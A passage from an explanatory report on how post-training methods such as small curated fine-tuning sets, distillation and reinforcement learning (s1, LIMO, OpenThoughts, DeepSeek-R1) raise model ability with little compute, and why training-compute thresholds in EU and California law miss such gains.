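# Post-training data, reward design and the limits of training-compute thresholds

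## Training stages, training compute and what a threshold counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Large models need so many that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and California law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Forecasters also use training compute to project what future models will be able to do.

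Both uses assume that the amount of arithmetic in training indicates the finished model's ability. For years it did, because developers improved language models mainly by making one large training run larger. More of the improvement now comes after that run, from practice on problems that a program can check, from examples written by experts or other models, and from longer reasoning when someone uses the model. How well a count of operations still measures ability depends on how developers build the model and which steps the count includes.

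### How developers build a language model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Most leading companies don't publish the details of their training. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes more than most, and its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers each stage of training for a pair of models.

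Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, which predicts each next token. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro, the larger of its two models, on 33 trillion tokens. The pretraining loss is the average error on text outside the training set, and a lower loss means better prediction. The result of pretraining is a base model, which holds a great deal of information and can continue almost any text but has had little training in answering questions or finishing tasks.

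Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with fine-tuning on examples. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses, using the same procedure as before on far less text. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek used simple rules or test programs to score attempts at tasks with a clear right answer. For other tasks, its staff prepared scoring guides and had the model itself act as judge, while also training it to judge better.

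*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Kaplan, chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

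DeepSeek did not post-train one model from start to finish. It made a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding and agent work (long tasks with tools), and gave each one its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then merged them by distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of teacher models. The student writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to it. In symbols, training minimises

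L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is specialist number i, wᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives that specialist, and D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

The finished model's performance still depends on how people run it. V4 has three settings, from quick answers to very long reasoning, and DeepSeek trained for each by varying the penalty on length during reinforcement learning. The model can also call tools, such as web search. With a larger reasoning budget, the smaller V4-Flash gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning problems, but it stays behind on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

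### Counting the operations

The compute for pretraining follows, to a good approximation, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6ND

To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters requires a second pass, backwards through the network, which takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

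For V4-Pro the value of N needs some care. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it divides most of them into blocks and sends each token through only a few, a design that engineers call a mixture of experts. Only 49 billion parameters do any work on a given token, and those are the ones to count:

C ≈ 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is 3 per cent below the European threshold. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would give about 3.2 × 10^26, which overstates the compute more than thirtyfold.

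Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, pretraining V4-Pro in a week would take about 51,000 A100s, and more in practice because chips never run at full speed throughout.

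Neither method is exact enough to settle whether V4-Pro passes 10^25, and two competent engineers could reach different answers. The 6ND formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, and this computation grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek raised that length from about 4,000 tokens to a million during pretraining. Post-training adds further compute, and if it came to more than about 3 per cent of the pretraining figure, the total would exceed 10^25.

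Generating text takes less compute per token than training, because it needs no backward pass. It takes about 2N FLOP per token, or roughly 10^11 for V4-Pro. Reinforcement learning involves both generation and training, because the model writes attempts and then learns from them, so it takes about 8N per token if training uses every attempt. If a developer gives a model of this size 100,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the total is 16 billion tokens and about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1 per cent of pretraining compute. Reaching 10 per cent would take roughly 150 times as many tokens.

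### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

A raw count treats operations in old and new training runs as equal, although methods improve. Effective compute corrects for this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains it as the raw computation that would produce the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. Suppose a developer once needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and better methods and data later reduce this to 2.5 × 10^24. The new methods are four times as efficient, so a 10^25 FLOP run that uses them amounts to 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, measured against the older date. A legal threshold would count the old and new runs equally, at 10^25 FLOP each.

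The multiplier depends on which performance metric is used and when in a model's life it is applied. Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on either. If the metric is pretraining loss, effective compute does not include any gains from reinforcement learning.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduces a related measure that puts a single technique on the same scale, so that improvements can be compared across tests that use different units. The measure, called the compute-equivalent gain, is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the estimated compute needed to match its score with the technique without using the technique. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solves 40 per cent of a problem set, and fine-tuning with another 10^22 FLOP raises this to 50 per cent.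 If only a 5 × 10^24 FLOP model could reach 50 per cent without the fine-tuning, the gain is 5. The fine-tuned model's total would be 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP under a rule that counts every operation.

Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results for a range of techniques. Most techniques had gains above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The table gives six of their estimates.

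| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13, question answering | About 0.01% | Same |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9, many tests | None | 10 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26, mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
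| Human labels on each reasoning step, used to train that second model | About 8, mathematics | About 0.001% | Same |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | About 5, science tests; more than 67, mathematics | About 10% | Same |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | About 10, range of tests | About 2.5% | Same |

The numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that the original researchers may have picked tests that favored their methods. A gain on one test is also weak evidence of a gain on others. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, has the largest gain they list, above 3,900 at following instructions, but no gain on many standard language tests. This is partly because the model was both trained and tested on human preference. A very large gain can also mean only that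 extra pretraining hardly helps with the task, so the technique is being compared with a weak alternative.

The gain from a new method can also vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function f(C) of compute, so the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C. A multiplier measured on small models will understate the benefit at the frontier if f rises with C and overstate it if f falls.

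### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators could test what models can do instead of relying on such an indirect proxy, but tests come too late for some purposes. A regulator that wants a developer to guard a model against theft during training, or to prepare safety evaluations in time, needs a signal before the model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this as the main reason AI laws use compute, which offers regulators an easy but imperfect way to identify models of possible concern in advance.

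Heim and Koessler set out the case in more detail. Large runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total compute before training starts. Afterwards, a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. The total is a single number that is roughly comparable across firms. It is also hard to reduce on purpose, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a company could deliberately make a model do badly on a test. Training cost also rises with compute. On Heim and Koessler's fairly optimistic assumptions about 2024 prices, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, which kept most universities and small firms out of scope.

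The research group Epoch AI gives much the same reasons in an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) attributes the appeal of compute thresholds to how the industry worked at the time. Progress required scarce chips and a lot of energy, which only a few companies had, so regulators could watch those companies and leave everyone else alone.

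None of these writers treats compute as a direct measure of danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations, from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. They conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, to select models for closer examination.

A compute threshold works best as a filter when nearly all training compute goes into one stage. That was the case in 2023, when the EU's law was taking shape. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining then made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total. Heim and Koessler therefore advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. Among the large models they knew of, fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent and at most 14 per cent, and outside developers fine-tuned models so often that re-measuring compute each time would be a burden. They knew that post-training could improve a model as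 much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. But they expected it to improve all models by roughly similar amounts, so that a small model would not overtake one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute.

That expectation is the part of the argument most vulnerable to later developments. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, report that DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. They write that they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier. They also found no standard method for measuring training compute across different designs, and they recommend that developers report both the parameter-based and the hardware-based estimate so that officials can compare them.

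### Three ways past a threshold

The simplest reason a training-compute threshold can miss a post-training gain is that the gain took very little compute, so the total barely changes even if the rule counts every operation. WebGPT, in the table, is an example. Its fine-tuning added about one ten-thousandth to the compute used to train the original model, but improved question answering more than a thirteenfold increase in that compute would have. An addition that small would push a model over the threshold only if the model was already just below it.

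In other cases, the compute is large but goes into a different model or process. Orca, a "student" model with 13 billion parameters, learned from answers written by two "teacher" models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues put Orca's own training at about 8 × 10^22 FLOP and GPT-4's at roughly 2 × 10^25, more than 200 times as much. A rule that counts only the student's training run leaves out the teacher's compute. It is not obvious that the rule should add all of GPT-4's training compute, though, since GPT-4 also served many other purposes. This method needs a teacher stronger than the student, so it cannot improve the most capable model of the day. Epoch AI lists other compute that rules may not count, including compute for reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning, and some of the compute for generating training data.

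A count of training operations also leaves out the compute used when a system runs, which can affect how well it performs. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, writes many candidate programs and submits a few. A version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates per problem did better than one with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand, although the larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

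Finally, a gain can come from human work, which is not compute. The step-by-step labels in the table come from a 2023 experiment in which people judged some 800,000 individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. At five seconds a step, that is more than 1,100 hours of work, and the true figure is probably much higher. Training on the labels took around 0.001% of the pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues left labour out of their cost estimates, so their figures make methods like this look cheaper than they are. The operation count includes only the model's training on the finished material, so it also omits the work of experts who write model answers and of engineers who design tasks and the programs that check them.

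Developers usually combine these methods. DeepSeek trained V4 using scoring guides that people had prepared, reinforcement learning for each specialist model, and a final round of distillation. Broadening a threshold's counting rule would bring in the compute used to train the specialists and other teachers, but it would do little about low-compute fine-tuning and nothing about the labels.

### Post-training, better data and low compute

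People discussing thresholds often conflate three claims about recent gains, each of which can be true without the others: that the gains come from post-training, that they come from better data, and that they need little compute.

Better data can improve a model before post-training starts. The base version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, against 37 billion for its predecessor, V3.2, yet it scores higher on most of DeepSeek's tests. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, it scores 68.3 per cent against V3.2's 65.5, but on the MATH set of competition problems it scores 57.4 against 60.5. Because these are base models, none of the gains come from post-training. DeepSeek credits architecture, data quality and training methods together, so the share due to data is unknown.

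Post-training does not always involve better examples. For example, a second model can pick the best of 100 solutions while the model that writes them stays unchanged. This method takes little compute in training, but each answer then takes 200 times as much compute to produce.

Minerva, the mathematics model in the table, shows that post-training on better data can still take a lot of compute. Google's researchers cleaned scientific papers in a way that kept the mathematical notation standard tools strip out, then fine-tuned an existing model on the result. On the hardest mathematics tests, the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 540-billion-parameter model that had not had the extra training. Fine-tuning the largest version took 29 days on 1,024 specialised chips and used about a tenth as much compute as pretraining. A tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^25 FLOP, which equals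 the European threshold.

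## What a thousand chosen examples can do: s1 and LIMO

Some of the smallest post-training runs on record use only about a thousand examples. In the first well-known case, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta for chat. They used 1,000 prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They picked 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or adapted the other 250 themselves. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answers equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65 per cent of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tended to prefer it to a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

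Zhou and colleagues explained this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. But their evidence came from people's preferences between chat answers, which depend heavily on style, so it provided little information about hard reasoning. Two groups took up that question in early 2025.

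### How s1 chose its examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half were mathematics problems from websites, and the rest included olympiad problems, standardised tests and 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace (the long working-out that a reasoning model produces before its answer) and a solution for each question.

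The researchers first filtered for quality. They removed questions on which Google's service had returned an error, leaving 54,116, and then those with formatting faults, such as references to missing images, leaving 51,581. They then filtered for difficulty. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, attempted every question, and the researchers removed any that either model solved, leaving 24,496.

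To make the set diverse, the researchers had another model sort the remaining questions into fields such as geometry and thermodynamics. They ranked the questions in each field from longest reasoning trace to shortest. They then repeatedly picked a field at random and a question within it, with each question half as likely to be picked as the one ranked above it, until they had 1,000 questions, including 384 they had already taken from sources they trusted. Only 53.6 per cent of the final solutions were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

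s1 then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already had general post-training, making five passes over the 1,000 examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. s1 also added a step at test time. When the model would otherwise stop reasoning, the software inserts the word "Wait", which makes the model continue and sometimes catch a mistake.

Fine-tuning raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong secondary-school students, from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, or from 8 problems to 15. With the extra reasoning, the model solved 17. Fine-tuning also raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 84.0 to 92.6 per cent, and on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 44.6, 85.5 and 73.3 per cent on the same three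 tests, so s1 beat it in mathematics but was well behind in science.

### What the selection added

To test whether the choice of examples mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other selections from the same pool. The scores are percentages.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and diversity | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
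| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly across fields | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 with the longest reasoning traces | 0 to 36.7 points below the chosen set (95% interval) | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| The full pool of about 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Selection seems to matter a good deal on AIME, where the model solved four fewer problems with random examples than with the selected ones, and did no better with the evenly spread set than before fine-tuning. It matters much less on MATH500, where every thousand-example set tested took the model above 90 per cent and the random set gave about three quarters of the improvement from the selected one. On GPQA Diamond, taking the longest traces did slightly better than using all three criteria.

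The comparison with the full pool, which people cite as evidence that a thousand examples are enough, can't rule out a large benefit from more data. With only 30 AIME problems, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from the full pool scoring 13 points lower to its scoring 20 points higher.

### The compute used

Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision used here. Sixteen chips for 26 minutes is about 7 chip-hours, so the most arithmetic the fine-tuning could have involved is

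7 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

The parameter-based formula gives a lower figure. The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and five passes make 23.5 million:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (23.5 × 10^6) ≈ 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the size of the pretraining set as 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model saw all of it, pretraining took

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

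Even the higher estimate for fine-tuning is about seven millionths of the compute used to train the base model, and one part in 400,000 of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Total training compute was about a third of that threshold both before and after s1's fine-tuning, while the model's AIME score nearly doubled.

Training on the full pool took 394 chip-hours, 56 times as much as training on the selected examples. Using the smaller set is a real saving for a university group, but the choice hardly matters for a compute threshold, because even the larger run used at most 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.04 per cent of pretraining compute. Careful selection reduces the compute needed, but the total is low mainly because fine-tuning is so much smaller than pretraining.

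### LIMO and knowledge already in the model

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on fewer examples, chosen from a far larger pool of tens of millions of mathematics problems. They discarded problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that much stronger models, including DeepSeek's R1, often got wrong. After balancing the topics, they had 817 problems. The solutions came from published answers, human experts and several models, and the researchers favoured those with long explanations of the hard steps and frequent checks of the work.

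The fine-tuned model scored 57.1 per cent on AIME 2024, up from 16.5, and 94.8 on MATH500, up from 79.4. (The starting AIME score is 10 points below the one in s1 for the same model, partly because Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.) Fine-tuning on larger sets gave lower AIME scores, 50.2 with 114,000 examples containing R1's reasoning and 6.5 with 100,000 examples containing ordinary step-by-step solutions. The second score is lower than the model's score before fine-tuning.

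Ye and colleagues also varied one factor at a time, using sets of 500 problems. Replacing the worst-rated solutions with the best-rated ones for the same problems raised AIME scores by about 15 points, and replacing easy problems with hard ones raised them by 16. The hard problems came from past AIME papers, so some of the second gain may come from practice on similar questions.

LIMO explains its results much as Zhou and colleagues explained theirs. It argues that if pretraining has given a model the necessary knowledge, a few good demonstrations can show it how to use that knowledge, and the number needed doesn't depend on how hard the task is. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise suggest that the ability to reason was "already present" and that fine-tuning activated it.

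The best evidence for this is a comparison between two base models. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model with the same architecture and number of parameters, on their 817 examples. It reached only 10.0 per cent on AIME and about 60 per cent on MATH500. They attribute the newer model's higher scores to better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. But the Qwen team had also increased its pretraining data from 7 trillion tokens to 18 trillion, so the newer model probably had much more pretraining as well. The comparison shows that the base model matters a great deal, but it doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity.

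In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. It did about as well as one trained only on correct reasoning, and better on GPQA (29.3 per cent against 23.4). The researchers suggest that the wrong answers may come from harder problems, which are useful to practise on. Either way, wrong solutions should have done harm if fine-tuning were teaching the model mathematics, so here too the model seems to learn a way of working more than a set of facts.

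### When more data kept helping

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of such data, points to a different conclusion about quantity. Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In a typical one, they changed one step of the recipe, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

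Their results support selecting for difficulty. Keeping the questions that a model rated hardest, or answered at greatest length, raised the average score by 4 to 6 points over choosing at random. They found no such benefit from using more diverse sources. In code, questions from the two best sources beat questions from sixteen by about 5 points. Filtering out doubtful answers didn't help either. Collecting sixteen different solutions to each question was often as useful as collecting more questions.

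More data kept improving the results. The first column below shows the model before fine-tuning, and the others show it after training on part or all of the final set.

| Test | No fine-tuning | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |

The twelvefold increase raised scores by 12 to 15 points on the AIME exams and by very little on the other two tests. Guha and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on LIMO's examples and on a revised version of s1's, and got better results with their own data.

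Model size may explain part of the disagreement. s1 and LIMO used a model more than four times as large, and the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best on larger models. A smaller model may have less existing ability for the examples to draw out. Even on the larger model, a thousand examples may not do as well as a much bigger set. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples and reported 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

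Some of the success of small training sets may come from repetition rather than careful selection. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of training updates fixed and varied how many different examples the model saw. A 7-billion-parameter model that went through 400 randomly chosen examples 128 times beat one that saw 51,200 examples once, by 12 to 26 points depending on the test. Much of the difference came from unfinished answers, which score nothing. Models trained with a single pass finished their answers within the length limit only 24 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent after 32 passes.

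This doesn't overturn what Guha and colleagues found, since they made five passes over their large sets and up to thirteen over their small ones. More data also helped in Kopiczko's experiments when the teacher, the model that wrote the solutions, was good enough. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, quadrupling the number of updates raised the best share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts from 55.0 to 66.6 per cent. The best result used 400 examples with the smaller number of updates and 1,600 with the larger.

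By 2026, the starting models had often already had this kind of training. *CHIMERA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on the 114,000-example OpenThoughts set lowered its scores, while a compact set of model-written problems raised them by 5.3 points on AIME 2024 and 4.3 on GPQA Diamond. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* gives a mathematical explanation for such cases. In its account, fine-tuning works best with a few hard examples, and too many can damage useful structure from pretraining. OpenThoughts' own results suggest that this isn't true in general, but it may hold for models that are already strong reasoners.

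Training on the larger sets still takes little compute by the standard of a compute threshold. In a sample of the OpenThoughts data, the average reasoning trace was about 11,600 tokens long. At that length, five passes over 1.2 million examples come to 70 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the 18 trillion used in pretraining. Each token takes about the same compute to train on in both stages, so the share of compute is also about 0.4 per cent. A developer who needs a thousand times as many examples as s1 used can therefore still get the gain with little extra compute.

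### How far examples replace compute

Models wrote many or all of the solutions in these sets, and the choice of model mattered as much as the choice of questions. Gemini, which wrote s1's solutions, scored 60.0 per cent on AIME 2024, and its student reached 56.7 with the extra reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues later had R1 rewrite the solutions to the same 1,000 questions, and the student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7 to 50.0. When Guha and colleagues used Claude 3.7 for the same job, the student scored 40.0 on AIME 2024, against 56.7 with R1. As with Orca, the student's operation count excludes the teachers' compute.

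The teacher model can be much smaller than the student. Kopiczko and colleagues got useful results by training a 7-billion-parameter student on solutions from a reasoning model with only 0.6 billion parameters, although longer training on those solutions lowered the student's best scores. Still, someone has to produce the first model that reasons well, usually with reinforcement learning, so good examples mainly save work for developers who are catching up.

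The Qwen1.5 result is strong evidence against reading s1 and LIMO as showing that data can replace pretraining compute. The older model scored 10.0 per cent on AIME after training, so it gained at most 10 points from the same examples that gave the newer one about 40. Heim and Koessler had expected post-training to improve all models by roughly similar amounts. Here it widened the gap between a weaker base model and a stronger one, which if anything supports using pretraining compute as a first filter.

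Researchers also dispute how much ability models already have before fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) sums up one objection: if a model already had an ability, a little training should be enough to reach its best performance, but many tasks take a lot. The paper suggests instead measuring how long a program one must add to a model for it to reach a given score. By that measure, pretrained models can already reach strong scores, and post-training makes the necessary program much shorter. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) presents evidence that the changes behind reasoning may go deeper than the stylistic ones that turn a base model into a chat assistant.

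That dispute doesn't matter for a compute threshold, which misses the gain under either account. Pretraining compute may set a rough limit on how much examples can improve a model, but a regulator can't tell from it how close the developer has brought the model to that limit.

The gains are also narrower than the headline scores suggest. Without the "Wait" trick, s1's score fell from 50.0 per cent on AIME 2024 to 26.7 on AIME 2025, and LIMO's fell from 56.3 to 44.6. The 2025 exam was probably somewhat harder, since R1 also lost about 10 points, but s1 lost more than twice that. Outside competition mathematics, the results are mixed. LIMO improved by 19 points on GPQA but by less than 4 on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and engineering problems. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, even 1.2 million examples did not improve the OpenThoughts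 model's score, which went from 12.7 per cent to 10.2.

Some of the improvement also depends on longer answers. At its best, s1 used about 7,300 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem. But longer answers can't be the whole explanation, because the original Qwen model still did worse than s1 when Muennighoff and colleagues let it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer.

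## Reward design and reinforcement learning: DeepSeek-R1 and after

Some of the best solutions in these small training sets came from DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. R1-Zero went from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning on examples in between, so its results show fairly cleanly what rewards can do without demonstrations.

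### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek gave the model questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them without grading the reasoning. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, it ran the attempt against a set of test cases. Attempts also earned a reward for keeping to the required format.

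The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the G attempts in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 were right, or all wrong, every attempt would score the same as the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. Useful questions are therefore ones that the model answers correctly some of the time.

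Training then adjusts the parameters θ to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Increasing ρᵢAᵢ makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The clip function and the minimum limit how much a single update can gain by changing those probabilities. The last term, with a small weight β, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version every 400 steps. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, estimates advantages with a second network that is usually about as large as the model. GRPO doesn't need that network, which saves memory and compute.

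Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts in total. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

The model's answers also became much longer. By the end of training, words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often, as the model rechecked its work more. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and scores and answer lengths jumped. Some of the improvement therefore depends on using more compute each time the model answers.

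DeepSeek didn't teach these habits with examples, but the base model had probably seen similar text. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with some web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this material enabled the model to produce plausible attempts, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and reinforce. The company removed pretraining text that overlapped with test questions, but acknowledges its filter can't catch paraphrases.

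### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make a model for the public, DeepSeek returned to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable reasoning traces. Most began as correct R1-Zero answers, which people and another DeepSeek model rewrote in a more natural style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning questions again, and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered test scores, but DeepSeek kept it for readability.
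3. It had the resulting model answer many questions several times and kept only correct answers, about 600,000 in all. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps, using programs to score reasoning and learned reward models to score helpfulness and safety.

The table shows the model's results at each of these stages. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers its answers to a reference model's. Codeforces is a website for programming contests.

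| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1's AIME score is only about 2 points above R1-Zero's. The extra stages mostly made the model better at following instructions and writing answers that people like, though its programming also improved a good deal. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the early drop in AIME score to the small size of the first fine-tuning set.

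### What the training cost

DeepSeek reports using 101,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for making the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is $294,000. This excludes staff, trial runs on a smaller model and the pretraining of V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts that pretraining at about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million.

The same article is the source of a widely repeated estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI wrote it in early 2025, before DeepSeek had published the size of its training steps, and filled the gap with numbers from the company's older work: 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts at each. With 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, this gives about 2.1 trillion tokens:

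8 × (37 × 10^9) × (2.1 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

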